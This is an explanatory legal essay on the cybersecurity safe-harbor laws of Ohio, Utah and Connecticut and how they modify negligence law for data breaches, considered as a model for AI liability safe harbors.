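# State cybersecurity defense laws as precedents for AI safe harbors

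## Data breach lawsuits and the question of reasonable security

Ohio in 2018, and Utah and Connecticut in 2021, passed laws that protect a business from some of the consequences of a data breach lawsuit if it was already following a recognized security framework. A framework is a published set of practices for managing a risk, and following it is usually voluntary. The best known is the Cybersecurity Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In Ohio and Utah, a qualifying business gets an affirmative defense, which the defendant must plead and prove, and which defeats a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. Connecticut's law shields the business only from punitive damages, which a court awards beyond compensation to punish or deter. These laws are examples of what lawyers call safe harbors, rules that give legal protection to those who meet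 stated conditions.

People who design liability rules for AI look at these laws because AI developers face a similar problem. Someone harmed by an AI system can sue the developer for negligence, and the court will ask whether the developer took reasonable care, but what counts as reasonable care in building AI is unsettled. An AI statute could use NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework the way Ohio's statute uses NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Judging that idea requires first understanding how the cybersecurity laws change ordinary negligence law.

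### What a breach victim has to prove

On October 3, 2012, hackers broke into the systems of Nationwide Mutual Insurance, based in Columbus, Ohio, through a flaw in another company's web hosting software. That company had issued a patch in 2009, but Nationwide had not installed it, according to the Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *Conn. Leads $5.5M Multistate Settlement with Nationwide Insurance Company* (2017). The hackers took Social Security numbers, driver's license numbers and other data on 1.27 million people, according to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Nebraska Joins Settlement with Nationwide Insurance over Data Breach* (2017). Many of them had never been customers but had asked for a quote, and Nationwide had kept their details.

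Suppose one of these people sues for negligence, which is a tort (a civil wrong other than breach of contract). The plaintiff has to prove that each of four things is more likely than not.

A data breach plaintiff must show that the company owed her a duty of care. Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, took this duty for granted in the California Department of Justice's *California Data Breach Report* (2016), writing that companies that collect personal data "have a duty to secure it." Courts have disagreed about whether the duty exists. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court recognized one for employers in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), while an Illinois appeals court declined to create one in *Cooney v. Chicago Public Schools* (2010).

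The plaintiff must next show breach of duty, meaning that the company's security fell below reasonable care. Much of the dispute in these cases is over this question, which also comes up outside negligence law. KMK Law's *Ohio's Data Protection Act* cites a suit against Home Depot under California's unfair competition law, in which the plaintiffs accused the retailer of failing to "maintain adequate and reasonable security measures."

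To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the company's poor security let the hackers in and that the theft caused the plaintiff's loss. The first is fairly easy to show if the company had not installed a patch for the flaw the hackers used. The second is harder when criminals may have got the same Social Security number from another company's breach.

Finally, the plaintiff must show damage. A stolen number that no one has misused may not count as an injury, and defendants often try to end the case on that point. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that courts have become more willing to accept identity theft or fraud as an injury that supports a lawsuit.

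The safe harbor laws are aimed at the second of these steps, which depends on the meaning of "reasonable." California's statute requires "reasonable security procedures and practices" without listing them, and most other laws are no more specific. *Defining "Reasonable" Cybersecurity* (Shackelford, Boustead and Makridis, 2023) points out that even the security firm FireEye was hacked in 2020, through its supplier SolarWinds. A breach is therefore poor evidence of carelessness. But a company also cannot show that its security work is complete. Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that publishes a widely used list of security controls, said in Government Technology's *Carrot or Stick* that no one carries out the center's recommendations in a month, or even in six. What is sensible also depends on a company's size, its budget and the data it holds. *Revisiting Reasonable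 Cybersecurity*, by a law professor at Georgia State University, calls the resulting body of law "an incoherent and ineffectual mess."

Still, the uncertainty is easy to overstate. Harris's office reviewed 657 breaches from 2012 to 2015 and found that fixes had been public for more than a year for nearly all the flaws that hackers exploited. A company that left such a flaw unfixed may not know exactly where reasonable care begins, but it has little reason to be surprised if it is told it fell short.

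### Why following a standard does not settle the matter

Following industry practice only partly protects a company from this uncertainty under common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a shipping case that a federal appeals court decided in 1932. In March 1928, two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the storm warnings that would have sent them to shelter. The tugs' owner could argue that most tug operators did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that common practice is usually a fair measure of care, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices," and that courts ultimately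 decide what care requires.

American courts still follow this rule. A jury may count a company's compliance with industry custom or a published standard in its favor, and a departure against it, but neither is conclusive. So a business that fully follows the NIST framework in a state without a safe harbor has good evidence for its defense but could still lose.

What, then, does a court measure care against, if custom is not enough? Hand gave his best-known answer in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident that it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

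B < P × L.

Suppose a retailer could spend $40,000 a year on a system that finds missing patches. A data breach would cost its customers $5 million, and the system would cut the yearly chance of one from 3 percent to 1 percent. The system would therefore prevent an expected loss of 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year. Because that is more than $40,000, a retailer that goes without the system is negligent. If the system would only cut the chance to 2.5 percent, it would prevent an expected loss of $25,000 a year, and going without it would be reasonable.

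Hardly any company can measure its own risk precisely enough to tell those two cases apart. A jury has to try years later, knowing that the breach did happen. The formula defines reasonable care clearly but does little to help a security officer write a budget. For companies that qualify, a safe harbor replaces that calculation with the question of whether their security program matched a listed framework closely enough. To that extent, Ohio's legislature set aside the rule of *The T.J. Hooper* by making conformity a defense rather than one piece of evidence among others.

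### Four ways to protect a defendant

A legislature that wants to reward good security can choose among several kinds of legal protection, which differ greatly in how much recourse they leave the injured person.

| Form | What the defendant must prove | What the plaintiff must prove | What the plaintiff can still win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative defense | That it met the statute's conditions | The usual four elements | Nothing on the claims the defense covers, if it succeeds; full damages if it fails and she proves her case |
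| Rebuttable presumption | That it met the conditions, after which the court presumes reasonable care | The usual elements, including enough evidence to overcome the presumption | Full damages, if she overcomes it |
| Limit on damages | That it met the conditions | The usual elements | Compensation, but not the barred category, such as punitive damages |
| Immunity | Only that it belongs to the protected class, or that the event does | That an exception applies, such as gross negligence | Nothing on the protected claims, unless an exception applies |

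An affirmative defense puts the burden of proof on the company, which must use its records and experts to persuade the judge or jury. GCN (2022), a trade publication on government technology, reported from a conference panel on the state laws that the drafters intended companies to bear this burden. A company that fails to prove the defense can win the case anyway, because the plaintiff must still prove negligence.

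A rebuttable presumption is weaker than a safe harbor. It requires a court to treat a fact as true until the other side disproves it. The plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove that the company was careless, so a presumption that the company was careful may add little unless the statute also demands stronger evidence than usual. The plaintiff can also still argue that the company's security was inadequate, for example because the whole industry had lagged, as Judge Learned Hand reasoned about tugboats in *The T.J. Hooper*.

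Barring punitive damages does not change how courts decide fault. Courts generally reserve these damages for conduct worse than ordinary carelessness, so a merely negligent company would seldom have paid them anyway. Plaintiffs' lawyers evidently saw a large difference between this limit and a full defense. Connecticut state senator Joan Hartley told Government Technology that her state settled on the damages limit after trial lawyers objected that an affirmative defense "tipped the scales unfairly."

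Immunity is the strongest protection, because the defendant need not show that it took any care. Tennessee and Nebraska come close to it for class actions. Private entities in those states are not liable in a class action over a cybersecurity event unless they were grossly negligent or worse, according to Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026). They need no security program to qualify. A victim can still sue alone, but few people will pay a lawyer to recover the cost of one stolen identity.

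Writers often blur these distinctions. The opening of GCN's article implies that all three states only block punitive damages, though the article later reports that Ohio and Utah offer a complete defense. *Carrot Beats Stick* (Curtiss, 2026) overstates the protection, describing Ohio's law as giving "effective immunity from civil lawsuits." The law firm Buckingham, Doolittle & Burroughs (2018) more accurately tells its clients that the safe harbor does not immunize them. Plaintiffs can still sue, and the company may have to pay for a long case before it can prove its defense.

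Even a company that proves the Ohio defense may not be fully protected. Weiner (2018), in *Ohio passes first-in-the-nation data protection law*, noticed that the statute entitles a business to "an affirmative defense" without stating its effect at trial. When he raised this with the bill's two sponsors, both agreed that the wording might not create a true safe harbor. The term's ordinary legal meaning, a ground that defeats the claim, is a good answer to that worry, but the courts would have to confirm that this meaning applies.

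### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

Much therefore depends on the frameworks, and the one that all three statutes name, the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, was not written to decide lawsuits. NIST (2024) describes the current version as a taxonomy of "high-level cybersecurity outcomes," which it groups under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that the organization protects the confidentiality of the data it stores, but the organization decides whether to use encryption and how strong it should be. The organization is meant to describe its current security and the security it should have given its risks, and then work on closing the gap. NIST says the framework is not a checklist of what all organizations should do. It has no pass mark, and NIST does not certify organizations that use it.

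Two companies can both follow the same framework in good faith and end up with very different defenses. Curtiss reports that the drafters of Ohio's law wrote of "conformity" with a framework instead of "compliance" because a framework is too general for anyone to comply with it in the strict sense. Brian Ray, a law professor who advised on the law, treats this looseness as a strength. In *Ohio's Data Protection Act and/as a Process-Based Approach to "Reasonable" Security* (2022), he argues that the statute in effect defines reasonable security as a process, and that a company qualifies by assessing its risks and responding to them in a disciplined way. This gives companies more guidance than the word "reasonable" alone, but a judge must still decide whether a particular company's process was good enough, so some of the old uncertainty remains in the test of conformity.

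### How the Ohio law came about

In the February 2016 report, California Attorney General Kamala Harris's office recommended the 20 Critical Security Controls from CIS, which are more concrete than NIST's outcomes, as a minimum for every organization that holds personal information. Failure to implement all the controls that apply to an organization, the office wrote, "constitutes a lack of reasonable security." Locke Lord's *New Ohio Data Security Law Offers Safe Harbor; May Signal New Trend* (2018) calls this a "reverse safe harbor" because a company that skips the controls falls short of the standard, but adopting them doesn't guarantee protection. The report was not law, and carried a notice that it was neither legal advice nor state policy. But it tied "reasonable" to a published list, and Curtiss credits it with creating the conditions for the state laws that followed.

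By Curtiss's account, which relies on the same 2022 panel that GCN covered, the push in Ohio came from the Nationwide breach. Regulators and state attorneys general investigated the company for five years. In the settlement talks, negotiators kept asking what reasonable security was, and no one could answer. Ohio's attorney general, Mike DeWine, then gathered a group of experts to work out which security practices businesses should follow and how to get businesses to adopt them. The group concluded that trying to frighten companies into better security had not worked, and that the state should offer them an economic incentive instead.

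Documents from the time are consistent with this account. DeWine launched the project, CyberOhio, on September 29, 2016, with draft legislation among its aims. The Ohio Attorney General's *Attorney General DeWine Launches CyberOhio Initiative to Assist Ohio Businesses* (2016) lists Kirk Herath, chief privacy officer at Nationwide Financial Services, as chair of the advisory board. Nationwide did not settle with the states until August 2017, so Herath led the board while his company was still under investigation. Other seats went to companies such as Wendy's and Cardinal Health, to universities (Ray was a member) and to security firms. The published list identifies no one as a consumer advocate or a plaintiffs' lawyer. The board's membership helps explain why it favored a liability shield, but it does not make the law a bad one, and people who have lived through a breach know things that others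 don't.

State senator Bob Hackett, the bill's main sponsor, gave Weiner a different account of its origin. He said the National Council of Insurance Legislators, on whose executive board he sat, had asked him to lead on a bill to reduce companies' exposure after a breach. Both accounts can be true. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Ohio Small Businesses Meet for Cybersecurity Roundtable* records that DeWine's office had been exploring draft language since the previous year, and in the Ohio Attorney General's *Data Protection Act Will Incentivize Cybersecurity to Protect Consumer Data* (2017) DeWine presented Hackett's bill as the first to come out of CyberOhio. Hackett introduced it on October 17, 2017, and it took effect in November 2018.

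Ohio's drafters deliberately avoided California's approach. The bill's text, which the law firm Vorys quotes in *Ohio Bill Would Create Cybersecurity Safe Harbor*, disclaims any intent to "create a minimum cybersecurity standard that must be achieved" or to make businesses liable for ignoring the frameworks. A company that follows none of them is therefore no worse off under the statute than it was before.

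Curtiss reports that the group also wanted relief from enforcement by the attorney general but did not get it into the bill. Ohio's defense covers only tort claims, so it would not have helped Nationwide avoid the $5.5 million it paid to 32 states and the District of Columbia (Ohio was not among them) over alleged violations of consumer protection laws. The defense could have mattered in *Galaria v. Nationwide*, a case in federal court in Ohio in which people whose data the hackers had taken sued for negligence, among other claims. But Nationwide would still have had to persuade the court that its security program reasonably conformed to a recognized framework even though a critical patch went uninstalled for three years.

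## What the Ohio, Utah and Connecticut laws require and what they give

Under Ohio's law, Nationwide's missing patch would have raised the questions of whether the company's written cybersecurity program matched a recognized framework closely enough and whether the company had followed that program. The program is a document that sets out administrative, technical and physical safeguards, such as staff training, a patching schedule and locks on the server room. Utah's and Connecticut's laws raise the same questions but word them differently, and the wording could decide a case. Law firms' summaries conflict on several points, so the table below follows the enacted texts: the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, the Utah Code's *Cybersecurity Affirmative Defense Act* (2021) and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Incentivizing the Adoption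 of Cybersecurity Standards for Businesses* (2021).

| | Ohio | Utah | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks that count | NIST Cybersecurity Framework; NIST 800-171; NIST 800-53 and 800-53a; FedRAMP; CIS controls; ISO 27000 series; certain federal security rules, for regulated businesses; the payment card standard plus another listed framework | The same list without the NIST Cybersecurity Framework; any applicable federal or state regulation; the payment card standard alone, for card data; or a "reasonable security program" | Same as Ohio |
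| How closely the program must match | "Reasonably conforms" | "Reasonably conforms" | "Conforms" |
| How closely the business must follow its program | "Comply" | "Reasonably complies" | "Complied" |
| What sets the program's scale | Size and complexity; activities; sensitivity of the data; cost of security tools; resources | The same five factors | The same factors except resources |
| Time to adopt a revision | One year | One year for a framework; a reasonable time for a regulation | Six months |
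| What the business wins | Affirmative defense to tort claims | Affirmative defenses to claims over security, response and notification | No punitive damages on tort claims |
| What forfeits it, apart from missing a condition above | Nothing further | Failing to act on a known threat | Gross negligence, or willful or wanton conduct |

### The choice of framework

All three laws let a business choose its framework, and the options differ a good deal. FedRAMP is the federal government's program for vetting cloud services, the ISO 27000 series is an international family of security standards, and NIST 800-53 and 800-171 are catalogs of specific controls. In *Ohio Provides Breach Litigation Safe Harbor to Businesses* (2018), ZwillGen asks why a business would adopt 800-53 when 800-171, roughly a slimmer version of it, qualifies the business for the same defense.

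To qualify in Ohio and Connecticut, a retailer that meets the payment card industry's standard must also conform to another framework on the list, even though that framework would be enough by itself. Utah accepts the card standard alone when the stolen data is the kind the standard protects. Nevada did something similar eight years before Ohio acted. Under a law in force since 2010, according to Crowell & Moring, a Nevada business that takes cards and meets the standard owes no damages for a breach unless it was grossly negligent or worse.

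Utah's list does not include the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, although people often describe all three laws as naming it. The law firm Honigman lists it among Utah's frameworks, and Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) states that Utah recognizes the same frameworks as Ohio. Brown, Scott and Lee noticed the omission in *Utah Establishes a Legal Safe Harbor for Companies That Adopt Data Security Programs* (2021). The omission was deliberate, as the Utah Legislature's comparison of two drafts of the bill, *Data Security Amendments* (2021), shows that the sponsor struck out the NIST framework and added the "reasonable security program" in the same revision.

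That program is Utah's own short standard. A business needs someone to coordinate its safeguards, procedures to detect, prevent and respond to breaches, and staff trained in those procedures. It must also run risk assessments that cover its network and software design and its handling and disposal of personal information, and adjust its procedures as circumstances change. The statute makes this program an alternative to conforming to a framework, joining the two with "or," but Brown, Scott and Lee present it as an additional requirement. Their reading would make Utah's law one of the strictest, when it is actually the most lenient of the three. A business that follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework probably does everything on Utah's list already, so their error affects what it has to prove more than whether it can qualify.

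### Following the program and keeping it current

Ohio's drafters put "reasonably" before "conforms" but not before "comply." Read literally, the law lets a program match the framework loosely but requires the business to do everything in the program. Few breached businesses could pass that test, because a hostile expert can nearly always find some lapse from written policy. An Ohio court might therefore take "comply" to mean following the program as a whole. Utah's legislators dealt with the problem in the text of their law. The Utah Legislature's *Data Privacy Amendments* (2020), a bill that never became law, would have protected a business that "complies" with its program, while the 2021 act protects one that "reasonably complies."

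Curtiss prefers Ohio's wording because a written program is useless if nobody follows it. That is true, but a strict rule also encourages companies to write vaguely. A company that promises to install patches "promptly" is safer under such a rule than one that promises to install them within 30 days, even if the second company patches faster.

The scaling factors let a dental practice qualify with a smaller cybersecurity program than a bank needs. Connecticut's law omits one of these factors, the resources available to the business, and Curtiss worries that this could push small hospitals into bankruptcy. The worry seems exaggerated, because the law still considers a hospital's size, and a hospital that doesn't qualify loses only its protection from punitive damages.

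The deadlines for revisions are a more practical difficulty. NIST published version 2.0 of its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024, which gave businesses until February 2025 to adopt it in Ohio but only until August 2024 in Connecticut. Six months is very little for a large organization, if Tony Sager is right about how long the CIS controls take. Some summaries give Utah's deadline as "a reasonable amount of time," but that applies only to amended regulations, such as the federal rules on health data. For a revised framework Utah allows one year, as Ohio does. (Ohio and Connecticut also still call the NIST document by its old title, "Framework for Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity," which version 2.0 dropped. Both laws require the current version, so a court would probably overlook this.)

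### Which claims the defenses cover

Ohio's defense applies to any claim "sounding in tort" which alleges that poor security led to a data breach. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *New Ohio Law Creates Safe Harbor for Certain Breach-Related Claims* points out that it does not cover claims for breach of contract or violations of statutes. A program that protects only "personal information," such as a name together with a Social Security number, earns a defense only for breaches of that information. To have a defense for breaches of other data that thieves could use to identify and defraud someone, the business must extend its program to that data.

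Utah has three defenses. One applies to claims that the business lacked reasonable security. The other two apply to claims that it responded badly to the breach or failed to notify the victims properly. To use either of these, the business must have had suitable protocols in its cybersecurity program and followed them.

Commentators disagree about whether Utah's defenses apply beyond tort claims. Honigman limits them to "certain tort claims," Crowell & Moring describe them as covering any claim, and Curtiss reads them as covering breach of contract. The text favors the broader reading. It gives a defense to "a claim," and the word "tort" appears nowhere in the act. The failed 2020 bill had "a civil tort claim" in the same place, so the legislature had narrower wording available and did not use it. The act also has a clause for contracts that choose Utah law, under which the defenses apply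 as fully as possible even if the lawsuit is in another state. That clause would be less useful if the defenses did not cover contract claims.

Utah's main defense covers only a claim that the business "failed to implement reasonable information security controls." It applies when a customer says the business broke a promise of reasonable security, but it may not apply when the customer says the business broke a promise to encrypt every file, because a business could leave some files unencrypted and still have reasonable security overall.

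A business loses all three Utah defenses if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to take known remedial steps within a reasonable time, and suffered the breach because of that threat. The act does not settle which side must prove this. Under the act, a risk assessment does not count as actual notice. Without that rule, a company would risk its defenses every time it looked for weaknesses, and some would stop looking. But the rule also seems to protect a company that finds a weakness through an assessment and doesn't fix it, at least until it receives notice in another way.

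### How little Connecticut's law gives

Connecticut's law only bars courts from awarding punitive damages on tort claims, and that bar does not apply if the security failure resulted from gross negligence or willful or wanton conduct. It does not change victims' right to compensation, the rules for certifying class actions, or the attorney general's enforcement powers.

Connecticut's common law already limits punitive damages to what the winning plaintiff spent on the litigation, less routine court costs. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of American law, describes Connecticut as one of only two jurisdictions with such a limit. In most states, a jury can add a large sum to punish the defendant.

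In Connecticut, as elsewhere, ordinary carelessness is not enough for punitive damages. A trial court ruling published by FindLaw describes them as a remedy for intentional torts, and Connecticut courts also allow them for recklessness. A business reckless enough to owe punitive damages has probably also been grossly negligent or wanton, so the safe harbor's exception for such conduct removes protection in nearly all the cases where a business would need it. The exception's boundary is uncertain because Connecticut's common law does not treat gross negligence as a separate category, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *Hanks v. Powder Ridge* (2005).

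Some Connecticut statutes provide for their own punitive damages. Under the product liability act, these can reach twice the plaintiff's compensation, and JD Supra reports that the state's Supreme Court refused in 2016 to apply the common-law limit to them. Few data breach suits are product liability cases, though. For most businesses, the cybersecurity law is probably most useful in settlement talks, where they can use their security records to answer a threat of punitive damages. Trial lawyers who opposed a full defense could understandably accept this narrower one.

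### Proving conformity without a certificate

The harder question in Ohio and Utah is what it means for a program to "reasonably conform" to a framework that has no pass mark. Ray's answer, that the law defines reasonable security as a process, relies on the frameworks being risk-based. Under them, an organization identifies the data it holds and the threats to it, judges how likely and harmful each threat is, chooses safeguards to match, and repeats the exercise as things change. On this view, a court would ask whether the company chose its safeguards by a sound process, rather than decide which safeguards it should have had.

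The wording of the Ohio Revised Code partly supports Ray's account. A program's scale is appropriate if it is "based on" the five factors, which is a test of how the business reached its decision. The program must also be "designed to" protect against anticipated threats, but it need not succeed. Ray's account fits some frameworks better than others. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework describes how to manage risk, while the payment card standard and the CIS controls prescribe specific measures. A company with an excellent process must still comply with the program that the process produced.

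The main practical objection is that it is hard for a company to prove it followed a good process. NIST issues no certificates and has no plans for a program to assess conformity. ZwillGen expects companies to have trouble proving that they conform, and sees the same problem with the federal health data rule, which makes some safeguards "addressable" rather than strictly required. A company would have to rely on internal records, outside audits and expert testimony, and the plaintiffs would hire their own expert to dispute its case.

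Mark Abramowitz, who testified against Ohio's bill, warned that judges would be "wading through hundreds of pages of technical documents" to rule on motions to dismiss, according to Katelyn Burgess's *Analysis: Ohio's Data Protection Act* (2018). Judges would more likely do that reading later in the case, because on a motion to dismiss they normally take the plaintiff's allegations as true, and this defense depends on facts that the company has to prove. The argument would usually wait until both sides had exchanged documents and questioned witnesses, which is the expensive part of a lawsuit. That delay is hard to reconcile with the forecast by the Ohio legislature's research staff, quoted by Quinn Emanuel, that the law would let courts "more promptly dispose of" breach cases.

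Companies can get a certificate for the main ISO standard from an accredited auditor. This would be strong evidence of compliance, though Ohio's law does not make it conclusive. CPO Magazine cites US defense contractors, who had to certify their own compliance with NIST 800-171 in 2017. Most of them managed it without a published audit standard, but certifying compliance to a customer is easier than convincing a jury of it after a breach.

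### One breach under three laws

Suppose a retailer has a written cybersecurity program that conforms to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. The program gives staff 30 days to install critical patches. One server goes 60 days without a critical patch, and hackers use the flaw to copy the names and Social Security numbers of customers who applied for store credit. The customers sue for negligence and for breach of the retailer's privacy terms, which promised reasonable security. They seek $2 million for their losses, which they can collect only once even if both claims succeed, plus punitive damages.

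In Ohio, the retailer can probably show that its program conformed to the framework. It must also show that it complied with the program, but it broke the 30-day rule. If the judge reads "comply" strictly, the defense fails and the customers' negligence claim goes ahead, though they must still prove it. If the judge accepts that a retailer can patch late once and still comply with the program as a whole, the negligence claim fails. The claim for punitive damages then fails too, because courts do not normally award them for breach of contract. The contract claim survives either way, so the retailer could still owe the full $2 million even if it wins the safe harbor argument.

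Utah's law offers the retailer a broader but less certain defense. The retailer cannot rely on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework itself, so it would present its program as a "reasonable security program" or show that it matched another framework on the list. Its program may well still count as reasonably compliant despite one server being patched 30 days late. The defense would then defeat the negligence claim and probably the contract claim too, since the retailer had promised reasonable security, so the customers would probably get nothing.

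Their best reply is the known-threat exception. Software makers usually announce a flaw when they release its patch. If the retailer's staff read the announcement, they arguably had actual notice of the threat and knew the remedy. The retailer's own 30-day rule also suggests 60 days was too long. In that case, the retailer loses the defense to both claims and again faces the $2 million and punitive damages. If the staff learned of the missing patch only from the retailer's own risk assessment, the exception would probably not apply.

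In Connecticut, the $2 million is at stake on both claims whatever the retailer proves, because the safe harbor affects only punitive damages. The retailer may not qualify for it, since the law requires that it "complied" with its program, without the qualifier "reasonably." But losing the protection would cost it little. To win punitive damages, the customers would still have to show something worse than carelessness, which one late patch does not suggest. If they did, and had spent $400,000 on the lawsuit, the common law would limit punitive damages to about that amount.

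### Later state laws

Iowa's 2023 law mostly follows Ohio's but replaces the scaling factors with a spending test. A program's scale is appropriate if running it costs at least the business's "maximum probable loss." Curtiss quotes the statute as defining this as the greatest "damage expectation" that could reasonably occur, meaning the total possible damage multiplied by its probability. A business that faces a $10 million loss with a probability of 5 percent would have to spend $500,000. Learned Hand's formula compares the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes, but Iowa's test requires the full $500,000 even if $100,000 of software would remove most of the risk. Curtiss also finds the test circular, because better security lowers the probability of a loss and therefore the required spending. If the program cut the probability to 1 percent, the business would have to spend only $100,000.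 The business makes both estimates itself and has a reason to make them low.

Like Connecticut's law, Texas's 2025 law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees bars only punitive damages, and it requires a security program suited to the size of the business. Oklahoma's 2026 law gives a defense to those who use "reasonable safeguards" and notify victims as required, without tying the safeguards to a framework. Laws passed in Tennessee in 2024 and Nebraska in 2025 shield businesses from class actions without requiring a security program. Quinn Emanuel considers Tennessee's law probably the most protective in the country, but it gives a business little reason to improve its security beyond what it needs to avoid gross negligence. The retailer with the late patch could defeat a class action in either state without showing a court its security program, unless the customers proved that leaving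 the server unpatched for 60 days was grossly negligent or worse.

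## Evidence on how the laws have worked

No court is known to have decided whether a company qualified for any of the three safe harbors. In June 2022, Government Technology reported that Senator Bob Hackett, who co-sponsored Ohio's law, was unaware of any case that had tested it. Curtiss still called the law untested in January 2026, but the footnotes to that passage lead back to the 2022 article. Both statements therefore rest on one legislator's recollection from more than four years ago.

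### What the courts have said

At least one later ruling does discuss the statute. Counsel Stack, a free legal database, lists two decisions from 2025 beside its copy of the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements* (2018). One is the Court of Claims of Ohio's *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025). The state lottery detected a breach on December 24, 2023, and told players about it in May 2024. The players, who had to provide personal details to play online games or collect their winnings, sued for negligence and on several other grounds.

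The players, not the lottery, brought up the safe harbor. They argued that if Ohio gives businesses a defense to claims of unreasonable security, Ohio law must contain a duty to provide reasonable security. Judge David Cain rejected the argument. By its terms, the statute does not "provide a private right of action," and he found nothing to suggest that legislators meant a state agency to be liable for poor security. His reading is consistent with the position of Ohio's drafters, who had disclaimed any intent to set a minimum standard. Legislators can provide a defense to claims they expect people to bring without creating a right to bring them.

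The ruling does not establish how closely a company's program must match a framework, or whether a company would lose the defense over one late patch. The Court of Claims hears suits against the state, and the lottery never tried to show that it had a qualifying program.

The other listed decision is *Giddings v. CBIZ Benefits & Insurance Services*, from a federal court in northern Ohio. Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025) appears to cover the same ruling. The court dismissed the claims for invasion of privacy and unjust enrichment but let the negligence claim continue, so the safe harbor did not end that claim at that stage, whatever part it played in the opinion.

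The class action against the City of Columbus might have tested the safe harbor. In 2024 hackers took at least 6.5 terabytes of the city's data and posted it on the dark web, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The brief responds to the city's arguments about immunity, standing, negligence and financial loss. None of its headings concerns the safe harbor, which suggests that the city did not rely on that defense in its motion to dismiss.

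A Franklin County judge dismissed the suit because an Ohio statute gives cities immunity from many tort claims, according to *Judge Dismisses Columbus Cyberattack Lawsuit Citing Legal Immunity*. A city with immunity has little use for a defense that requires it to prove the quality of its security. A city also probably could not use a defense that the legislature wrote for businesses.

These findings come from general web searches and free legal sites. For Utah, a search returned only the statute and law firms' alerts. The searches did not cover court dockets, Connecticut's courts, or paid legal databases such as Westlaw and Lexis. A trial judge could have ruled on one of the safe harbors in a little-noticed order.

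### Why there are so few rulings

Some data breach cases end before anyone examines the company's security, because the judge finds that the plaintiffs lack standing. To have standing, a plaintiff must have an injury that the defendant's conduct caused and that a court can remedy. *GRSM Multi-State Team Secures Dismissal of Ohio Data Breach Class Action*, by the defense law firm Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani, describes one such case, against a nonprofit treatment provider hit by a cyberattack around June 2024. The judge dismissed it because the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone had misused their information, or that they had lost money and not been reimbursed. The firm acknowledges that many courts have found similar allegations enough for standing.

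Ohio's state courts have since become more open to these suits. *Jessica v. Ohio Dept. of Job & Family Servs* (2025) arose after criminals exploited a flaw in the state's unemployment system to take over people's accounts, and the state paid about $189,000 in fraudulent claims. The trial court dismissed a claimant's suit because it considered her risk of identity theft speculative. The Ohio Court of Appeals reversed, deciding a question it believed was new to the state's appeals courts.

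It drew three considerations from federal cases. A risk of identity theft is more likely to count as an injury if the hackers targeted personal data, if someone has already misused some of the stolen data, and if the data is long-lasting, such as Social Security numbers. All three applied to the claimant's case. Three months later, Judge Cain relied on this decision when he found that the lottery's players had standing.

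There is good evidence that a lack of standing ended some Ohio cases early, but this cannot fully explain the lack of rulings on the state's safe harbor. In 2016, two years before the safe harbor existed, a federal appeals court found that the victims of the Nationwide breach had standing. Plaintiffs suing in federal court in Ohio have been able to rely on that decision for as long as the safe harbor has been in effect.

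The nature of the defense probably explains more. The company has to prove facts to use it, but an Ohio judge cannot consider outside evidence on a motion to dismiss, as the state's Court of Appeals noted. The company therefore normally has to wait for summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence both sides have gathered, or for trial.

The case against CBIZ got past the first stage only in June 2025. A month later, another federal judge in Ohio let hospital workers pursue claims for negligence and breach of an implied contract, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bon Secours Data Breach Negligence Suit Survives Dismissal Bid* (2025). Either defendant might still raise the safe harbor later.

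A company that got that far would have little guidance on what to prove. Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security told Government Technology in 2022, more than three years after the law took effect, that his organization was still talking with Ohio officials about how to assess "reasonable" efforts to follow its controls. One suggestion was for companies to record why they had adopted some controls and left out others. A company could show that record to a judge, but a plaintiff's expert could also use it to attack the company's choices.

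Defendants also have other defenses that are quicker to use. Columbus had immunity, and the lottery successfully argued that it could not be sued for negligence over its cybersecurity decisions. Defendants can invoke the economic loss rule too, which often prevents people from recovering purely financial losses through a negligence claim. In *Brickman v. Maximus, Inc.* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio used the rule to bar a nurse anesthetist's negligence claim. A defendant that can win on one of these legal points has no reason to start by arguing over NIST's framework.

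A weaker explanation is that Ohio's safe harbor doesn't cover some claims, such as contract claims. A company that defeats a negligence claim may still have to fight a contract claim, so the defense is less useful to it. But that doesn't explain why the company wouldn't use the defense against the negligence claim.

Contract claims do not reliably survive either. Judge Cain dismissed the contract claim against the lottery because its online privacy policy was too general to be a binding promise. In January 2023 a federal court in southern Ohio dismissed negligence and contract claims against a health system, according to Health Law Weekly's *U.S. Court in Ohio Allows Cyberattack Action to Proceed, But Trims Claims* (2023). The patients could continue with claims for unjust enrichment and breach of fiduciary duty. Breach of fiduciary duty is generally a tort, so the safe harbor might cover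 that claim.

Cases may be settling early, since class actions that survive a motion to dismiss often settle. Plaintiffs' lawyers might accept less money from a defendant with a strong security program, without any judge mentioning the safe harbor. Evidence of this would have to come from settlement papers or the negotiating lawyers, and none has surfaced.

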